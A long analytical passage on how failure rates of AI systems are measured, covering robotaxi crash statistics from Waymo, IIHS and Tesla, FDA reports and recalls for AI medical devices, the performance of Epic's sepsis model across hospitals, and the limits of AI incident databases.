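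The 82 per cent reduction is an average, and results also vary widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total and include cases in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which better driving software can only partly prevent.

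Pooling all software versions since the service began hides changes in the crash rate over time. An example on Waymo's data hub uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. If that count still stands, there were 46 more crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate would then have roughly halved, although changes in Waymo's routes or counting rules could explain some of the fall.

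### A second count by an insurers' institute

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They deleted hundreds of duplicates, then removed cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred, leaving 736 crashes.

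Waymo deals with human under-reporting by concentrating on severe crashes and adjusting the human injury crash rate upward. IIHS instead lowered the automated count. Its researchers read each report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. They treated any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, whatever the other damage, but did not treat a crash as reportable merely because someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified: 89 involving Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

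IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its driverless mileage. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened without a human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate for the same places and years. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be between roughly 59 and 75 per cent.

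This range leaves out the uncertainty in the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. If they had judged twice as many Waymo crashes reportable, the reduction would have been 36 per cent. The result for injury crashes depends less on that judgement. IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent in those crashes, almost the same as the 82 per cent Waymo found.

The city results agree less well. IIHS found reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a rate 4 per cent above the human one in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes and 84 per cent fewer airbag crashes. IIHS counted milder crashes, covered an earlier period and built its own human benchmark, and any of these could have contributed to the gap. Waymo's cars may avoid severe crashes in dense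 traffic much better than they avoid minor ones.

### Disputes over the comparison

The correction for unreported human crashes is an estimate without a confidence interval. It is based on national surveys, police reports and insurance data, and Waymo concedes that reporting habits may differ between cities. Its effect is moderate. Without it, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. The airbag comparison also shows an 82 per cent reduction, with no correction. If people leave some airbag crashes unreported, Waymo's true advantage in that comparison is larger.

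Waymo's own injury count may be slightly incomplete. Since June 2025, the federal order has no longer required companies to report every crash with an alleged injury, though Waymo says it does. For example, Waymo does not have to report a crash in which another car bumps one of its vehicles and causes $600 of damage, and a passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, and the airbag count is unaffected because every airbag deployment must still be reported.

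Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars with poor brakes. A critic can reasonably say that a robotaxi should be safer than a sober professional in a new car. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate comparable rates for sober drivers or taxi drivers.

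There is some evidence that the age of the cars accounts for little of the difference in injury rates between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. To match Waymo's injury rate, sober and attentive drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver.

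Routes matter because human crash rates vary widely from place to place. The matched benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would not suit either city. Weighting the benchmark by area corrects for much of this variation, but not for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and the public traffic data give only annual averages. A taxi fleet would therefore look worse than it should if it works late, and better if it drives mostly by day. The result also does not cover driving in heavy snow, which Waymo's present cities do not get.

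Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, which probably lowers their injury rate somewhat because nobody is inside to be injured. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag deployment rate shows a similar reduction.

Waymo also did the comparison itself, choosing the outcomes, building the benchmarks and supplying the mileage. But it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and released the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation. IIHS reached a similar result for injuries with its own method, but it relied on the same mileage and on crash reports Waymo had written.

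NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of crash reports, but it checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints, and can impose fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily, and no comparable checks or fines apply to it. However, only a very large error in the mileage would reverse the finding. If Waymo had driven only half the miles it claims, its injury rate would double and still be 64 per cent below the human rate.

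### Tesla and other operators

For other companies, anyone can count the crashes in NHTSA's files and sort them by severity, but calculating a crash rate also requires driverless mileage. The federal order also lets companies claim confidentiality for the written account of a crash, the version of the driving system and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Without the written account, outsiders can't easily repeat IIHS's judgement of which crashes people would have reported. They also can't tell whether an update changed anything if they don't know which version the car was running.

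According to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, the news site Electrek counted 14 reported crashes between the launch of Tesla's Austin service in June 2025 and January 2026. Electrek estimated from Tesla's earnings material that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor crash per 229,000 miles, so Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

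That conclusion does not follow. The same article gives Waymo one reported crash per 98,000 miles, which by this reasoning would make Waymo more than twice as dangerous as a human driver. The federal files include contacts so slight that few people would report them. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour.

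Comparing Tesla with Waymo is fairer. The estimate is consistent with Tesla crashing more often, but 14 crashes are too few to establish this. The 95 per cent interval for Tesla's rate runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, which just includes Waymo's rate. Waymo's record also includes years under the wider reporting rule, and the companies drove in different places.

The estimate is also out of date. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, one of them classed as a remote-operator collision. Whether that crash belongs in Tesla's failure rate depends on whether remote operators count as part of the system. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a few Cybercabs. These vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals,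 so crashes from the earlier service are not necessarily representative of theirs.

More such fleets are likely. In July 2026, Zoox received a federal exemption that allows it to sell rides in its purpose-built cars once it has the necessary state permits (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026).

An outsider can still calculate how far a company must have driven for its crash rate to match that of human drivers. The figures from IIHS imply that human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities. At that rate, Cruise would have driven 12.5 million miles for its 50 crashes, and Zoox 2.5 million for its 10. If a company drove less than that, its cars crashed more often than human drivers did. This is only a rough test, because the companies drove in different mixes of places and some of the crashes may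 have happened with a human supervising.

### Disengagements and extra variation

California's disengagement reports do come with mileage. Pan and colleagues used it, together with 479 disengagements from the two years to November 2019, to ask whether the cars of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox were improving. For each company and each month t, they modelled the expected number of disengagements as

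expected count = miles driven × e^(α + βt).

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β is its monthly trend. If β is −0.07, the rate per mile falls by about 7 per cent a month. Because the formula includes mileage, a company that drives twice as far in one month is expected to have twice as many disengagements, and the increase does not count as deterioration.

The standard error of β depends on how widely the monthly counts scatter around the fitted curve. Suppose the curve predicts 9 disengagements in a month and the company reports 15. The squared difference is 36, and dividing it by the prediction gives 4. Under the Poisson model, this value averages about 1. The overdispersion ratio φ is the sum of these values over all months, divided by the number of months minus two, because the curve has two fitted parameters.

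For Waymo, φ was 2.03, so the corrected standard error is 0.016, which is the Poisson standard error of 0.011 multiplied by √2.03. This correction brought Waymo's estimated trend of −0.021 within the range expected from chance. The intervals below use the corrected standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
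| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.4% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction. The evidence for Cruise is more convincing because its counts vary little more than would be expected by chance. If its rate kept falling by 7 per cent a month, it would drop by about four-fifths in two years. Zoox drove too little to show whether its rate was changing.

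Pony AI's result is weaker than its interval suggests. The data come from an earlier, more detailed analysis by Hong, Min and colleagues, who found that all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Those few disengagements over so few miles produced an initial rate of about 10 per 1,000 miles, compared with about 0.1 at the end. Much of the fall may reflect problems with those two cars.

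That earlier analysis followed 482 individual cars instead of monthly totals. Each car's disengagement rate at time t was

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the car's daily mileage and λ₀(t) is a rate per 1,000 miles that the whole fleet shares. Hong, Min and colleagues fitted several standard curves from software reliability to λ₀(t), along with a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. They concluded that the rates of Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI were falling and that Zoox's was constant at about 0.6.

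The two analyses disagree about Waymo, perhaps because its estimated rate rose before it fell. The parameters that Hong, Min and colleagues estimated for Waymo imply a rate of about 0.076 per 1,000 miles at the start, 0.094 after eight months and 0.056 by the end. A model that allows only a steady trend averages the rise and the fall, so it shows little change. Waymo may well have improved in the second year, but the parameter estimates are too uncertain to confirm it.

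Hong, Min and colleagues also tested whether some cars had higher disengagement rates than others in the same fleet. They multiplied each car's rate by a random factor with an average of 1 and estimated how much that factor varied within each fleet. The variance was close to zero for all four companies, as one would expect if the disengagements came mainly from software that every car in a fleet shared.

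If Waymo's disengagements varied more than chance allows between months but not between cars, the cause probably affected much of the fleet at once. It could have been a new software release, a move to harder streets or new instructions to test drivers. The evidence is thin because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise's about half of one, so the test could have missed moderate differences between cars.

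Even a well-measured disengagement rate is a poor substitute for a crash rate. Researchers use disengagements because they are plentiful and blame for a collision is often hard to assign. But the disengagement rate depends on the test driver as well as the software. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will have more disengagements and probably fewer crashes. The rate also depends on where the cars are tested. Cruise and Zoox tested on the crowded streets of San Francisco, where any driver has more reason to intervene.

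Disengagements are also much more frequent than severe crashes. Waymo's test cars disengaged about once every 12,000 miles, while its driverless cars have had a crash that deployed an airbag about once every 3.4 million miles. Most disengagements could not have led to a crash that severe, and the reports do not identify the few that might have. Disengagement rates can't be tracked from testing into driverless service, because a driverless car has no human driver to take over.

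## Field reports and repeat validation of medical AI

Medical AI has no counterpart to Waymo's published mileage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78 per cent of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). The agency's public records do not show how often doctors use any of them. Companies and hospitals send the FDA reports of things that went wrong. These reports cover the whole market but not the number of times each device was used. Researchers also measure a product's accuracy at hospitals that already use it. Their studies record how many cases the product handled, but each covers one product at a few sites.

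### How a failure reaches the FDA

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to. It must also report a harmless malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about devices of every kind, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

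The other public record is the list of recalls. In a recall, a company withdraws or corrects a defective product. One recall can cover thousands of copies with the same defect, so counting recalls doesn't measure how many failures those defects caused.

The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the database's reports alone can't establish how common an event is. People under-report events, reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the frequency of use is unknown. A device with three hundred reports could therefore have a high or low failure rate.

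Researchers can sometimes obtain the missing exposure data. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used the manufacturer's yearly US sales figures for a gel that doctors inject to protect the rectum during radiotherapy. Sales measure exposure fairly well when each unit goes into one patient. They would be a much weaker measure for software, because one hospital may run a program on ten scans a week and another on a thousand.

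In March 2026 the FDA launched a new reporting system, which it planned to extend to medical devices by the end of May. The system publishes reports in real time, but publishing them faster does not show how many times a device was used.

### Counts of reports and recalls

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63 per cent of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples had 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app, had 275. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of reports, but its table does not support this, since the four largest product categories together make up 82 per cent.

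A product with many reports is not necessarily bad, since some manufacturers may report more diligently than others. Many of the DarioHealth reports describe mistakes by users, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The only two reports classed as deaths concerned DarioHealth users, and neither linked the death to the device. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

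The reports also lack details analysts need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, so nobody could compare sites. The reports did not show whether the reporter was a health professional in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent of reports on medical devices in general. Babic and colleagues could not calculate a failure rate, rank products by safety or, in many cases, tell whether the AI part of a device was involved in the event.

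Recalls are somewhat easier to analyse because every device has a clearance date. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

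That share exaggerates the early risk somewhat, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study. Lee and colleagues also estimated the proportion of devices still free of recalls, allowing for different lengths of follow-up, at 96.6 per cent after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. The yearly risk of a first recall therefore fell from 3.4 per cent in the first year to about 1.6 per cent in the next two years and 0.9 per cent in the two after that. This is a hazard rate, as used for pumps, but it is measured per product per year on the market, regardless of how many patients the product has served.

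*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. This count may be lower than Lee and colleagues' because the data end in August 2024, three months before Lee and colleagues searched, and because the two teams matched devices to recalls separately.

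Only 52 of the 903 devices had any report in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. The search relied on product and manufacturer names and may have missed some reports, but the absence of reports is still poor evidence that a device works.

Both teams looked for features that predict a recall. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Ren and colleagues found a weaker association for devices whose records lacked information on clinical studies (hazard ratio 1.39, 95 per cent interval 0.84 to 3.52). Because the interval includes 1, the data are also compatible with no difference.

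Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch too early. But those companies' products may also be used in more hospitals, where more people can notice a defect. Neither study had the usage data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Wrong predictions that nobody reports

Babic and colleagues think that many problems with medical AI, perhaps most, never meet the FDA's definition of a reportable event. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Even with a good device, one in five patients given that estimate would be healthy, so the doctor has no malfunction to report.

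Now suppose the device gives 100 patients the same 80 per cent chance of having the disease, and only 30 have it. If the device were accurate, about 80 would have it, give or take eight, so this one is clearly faulty. The fault shows only when someone looks at all 100 results together, but the reporting system collects events one at a time. Single reports also can't reveal a higher error rate among older patients, or a gradual decline in performance as the patient population changes.

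Staff may also work around a poor tool. If emergency doctors find that a program for prioritising patients doesn't help, they will probably ignore it without telling the manufacturer.

Even a reported error can be hard to classify. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow, then developed serious chest pain. A later scan showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury but traced the error to a human analyst. Whether this was a failure of the AI system depends on whether the analyst counts as part of it. The same question applies to Tesla's remote operators.

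### One sepsis model at many hospitals

Repeat validation avoids these problems by checking every patient, including those for whom nobody noticed an error. The most studied example is a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. The model's *sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases it flags, and its *positive predictive value* is the share of its alerts that are correct. A model therefore has at least two failure rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms, and moving the alert threshold lowers one but raises the other.

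Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and others tested it on admitted patients. They found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33 per cent) and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12 per cent). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures.

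The accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model varied widely in later tests. Researchers often measure accuracy with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Published values for the model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

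Epic's own range was 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined outside results on more than 900,000 patients and found an average of 0.65, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a hospital can't use it to predict its own result. Results varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83. The analysis attributed 99.7 per cent of the variation to real differences instead of chance, but chance variation is tiny in samples this large, so the percentage doesn't show that the differences were large.

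In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. To make the systems comparable, they chose for each one the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, so the results differ in measures other than sensitivity.

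| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among visits without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Correct alerts, as a share of all alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

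Across the four systems combined, about 8 per cent of visits without sepsis trigger a false alarm. Michigan's rate is about twice that and MetroHealth's about half. A single national threshold would not solve the problem. If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would have fewer false alarms but catch less than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the lowest false alarm rate but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because it had far fewer cases to find. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon and the model performed equally well, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct instead of a fifth.

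The last two rows of the table concern an exclusion that Epic recommends. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of how well the model ranks patients. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a useful warning should count these patients as missed, which lowers the 60 per cent to between 42 and 54 per cent.

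Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital, and Michigan and Oregon, both specialist centres, had more complex patients. Each site had also adjusted the model to its own records so, strictly speaking, the four sites were running different versions.

The measured failure rate depends as much on the unit of exposure as on the site. The model produces a score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13 per cent of the visits with an alert involved sepsis, but only 2 per cent of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of its onset. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*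 (2026) reports that another model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

The second version of the Epic sepsis model performed better than the first at every site. At 60 per cent sensitivity, 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second, so a failure rate for "the Epic sepsis model" would mix the two.

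### When clinicians act on a correct warning

A tool that helps patients changes the outcomes researchers use to judge it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses another 100 who would. Its sensitivity is 67 per cent, and 20 per cent of its alerts are correct. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 200 cases, the hospital's records will show 100 cases among the flagged patients. Sensitivity will then appear to be 50 per cent, and 10 per cent of alerts will appear correct. If staff later began to ignore the alerts, more patients would develop sepsis and both measures would rise again.

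Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert may prompt the culture and the antibiotics, so a false alarm in a patient whose organs are failing for another reason can be counted as a correct prediction. A sepsis case that both the model and the doctors missed is not counted as sepsis.

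Wong and colleagues warn that such effects may have inflated the model's accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that the number of sepsis cases stayed close to its historical level at all four systems after the new version arrived. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the old version was already sending alerts during the historical period, and cases prevented by alerts could partly offset extra diagnoses prompted by them.

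The cleanest remedy is silent testing, in which the model scores every patient but nobody sees the scores, so they can't affect treatment. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Once the new version was in use, only the old one ran silently, so alerts could influence the new version's results more directly. A silent test before launch avoids that conflict, but it delays any benefit and cannot detect later drift.

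A hospital could instead withhold a random tenth of the alerts. In the example above, that means withholding alerts for 100 patients, about 20 of whom would develop sepsis. The hospital would learn that roughly 13 to 29 per cent of alerts are correct, but about ten people would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. Few hospitals could justify this unless they seriously doubted that the alerts helped.

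Other methods leave care unchanged but give less certain answers. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis with an earlier end point, the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The model's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. With this end point, warnings that came after doctors already suspected sepsis no longer count as successes, but it does not correct for cases where the alert itself prompted the order.

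Doctors could also review a sample of alerts and judge whether each patient had been at risk. Their time is expensive, though, and they would have to guess what would have happened without treatment. A statistical model can estimate this from similar untreated patients, but only if the records contain everything that influenced the decision to treat.

### What the FDA has asked

The FDA took up these problems in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), where it acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks can't predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked companies and hospitals which performance measures they use after release, where their data come from, how they combine automatic monitoring with expert review, and what prompts them to investigate further. It also asked how patterns of use affect performance over time, which is closely related to the problem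 of averted outcomes. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to ensure that monitoring does not become too burdensome, and pointed out that hospitals differ in resources. The objection is reasonable, because a small hospital is less able to run its own validation and less likely to resemble the large centres that publish theirs.

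In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes three forms of monitoring that the agency suggests: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for declining performance. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, notes that the agency has endorsed this approach before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to use it.

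The review of samples would come closest of the three to producing a failure rate, because the reviewer knows how many outputs were in the sample. If the assumptions behind the rule of three hold, 300 randomly chosen outputs without an error would put the error rate below 1 per cent. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, and is accepting more until 19 October. Neither the 2025 request nor the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes what companies must do.

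## Incident databases and surveys without a count of use

Most AI products have no mandatory reporting scheme like those for automated cars and medical devices. For chatbots, image generators and hiring software, the main public records of failures are databases that volunteers, editors and software compile from news stories. These databases count harmful events, but the people who run them don't know how many conversations or job applications the systems handled, and they never hear of failures that nobody publicises.

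### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Most submissions are news articles. Human editors check that each one describes an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and they group articles about the same event into one incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. By 27 July 2026 the database held 1,597 incidents, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026).

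The yearly count depends on what a small group of people read. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submit articles they come across. If a few of them became busier or lost interest, the count could change even if AI systems did not.

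The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software collects clusters of news articles in many languages, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

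The OECD monitor links related articles only within a four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit over it and the settlement can count as three incidents. It also includes general stories about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching records. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

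Many other harmful events never enter either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The story then has to be found and accepted for inclusion. If half of the remaining events got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2 per cent would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. A credit model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes may never appear, because the harm is hard to notice.

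### Three factors in one count

A database count is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = E × h × r.

E is exposure, h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and r is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. The invented figures below show three ways the count for one chatbot could double.

| | Conversations | Harmful events per million | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
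|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if use grew | 400 million | 5 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if reporting grew | 100 million | 5 | 40% | 200 |
| Second year, if the chatbot got worse | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |

A count of incident reports alone can't show whether each conversation has become more or less dangerous. Booth (2026), in an article for TIME, cited a 50 per cent yearly rise in incident reports as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. But the widespread adoption that the article also mentions could produce such a rise by itself.

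Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crash reports for automated cars in NHTSA's files for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

That fall is less certain than it looks. To estimate mileage for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues started from Waymo's announced total and assumed that Waymo drove between 49 and 68 per cent of all automated miles. The 68 per cent is Waymo's share of crash reports. If Waymo also drove 68 per cent of the miles, all the cars together would have driven about 137 million miles in 2025, and the rate would be about 7.5. The June 2025 exemption for some minor crashes also made crashes less likely to be reported. At 137 million miles, about 270 unreported crashes of this kind would explain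 the whole fall.

### A press record checked against an official one

California's mandatory collision reports for test cars can be used to check incident counts based on press reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the California reports with 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database. The incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57 per cent of the months in that period had none.

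From 2019 onwards, when both records were available, the correlation between the monthly counts in the official and press-based records was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the press count by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. The official record had at least one collision every month and as many as 22, while the press-based record never had more than four.

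Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemic monitoring, which run from no evidence of harm, through rapid expansion, to harm that is rare and under control. The phases based on the two records matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement.

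Low monthly counts explain part of this poor result. The monthly press count had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Under the Poisson model, chance alone would produce a variance equal to the mean, so only about a sixth of the variation can reflect real changes in the underlying rate. Even a perfect record of those changes would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the press count.

The two records also cover different things. The press-based record includes crashes in other states, incidents involving Tesla's driver assistance system, and a 2017 case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from Abraham and colleagues' choice of records to compare rather than from journalists' selection of incidents.

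Media attention can still make a press-based count of incidents rise while the actual number falls. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its service. Cruise's collisions in the official record fell almost to zero, but the press-based count rose because coverage increased.

### Corrections for delay, exposure and attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the press count in three ways, starting with reporting delay. Reports appeared on average 170 days after an incident, so counts for recent months are too low. They fitted a curve to past delays and used it to estimate how many reports were still to come. The curve has a median of about 17 days and a very long tail. It implies that about 59 per cent of reports arrive within 30 days, so a count of two incidents at that point would be corrected to about 3.4. The method cannot account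 for incidents that nobody reports.

To correct for exposure, they used the test mileage that companies report to California, which covered only four years of the period. They found 1.67 incidents per million miles, with a downward trend that could easily be due to chance. The calculation divides incidents from several states by California mileage alone, so the result is not a usable crash rate.

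They did not correct the vehicle count for media attention because they judged that spikes in coverage were brief. They did correct the count for *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), using the number of Google searches for the word. A regression removes the part of the incident count that rises and falls with searches. But if more fraud leads more people to search, the correction also removes some of the real increase in incidents.

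There is no official record of deepfake incidents or use. Abraham and colleagues used a substitute for exposure, counting how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. After the corrections, the 296 incidents showed a jump in March 2022, and the level stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump persisted when they varied the model's settings, but that does not validate the measure of exposure. Bookmarks reflect programmers' interest rather than the number of fakes people make, and they leave out everyone who uses a commercial app.

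Since the statistics failed to reproduce the official record for cars, Abraham and colleagues recommend that panels of experts decide which phase a type of incident is in. The experts can use the statistics alongside what they know about the industry. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with their own reasoning instead of convening a panel. After setting aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, they use the incident reports to identify Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023.

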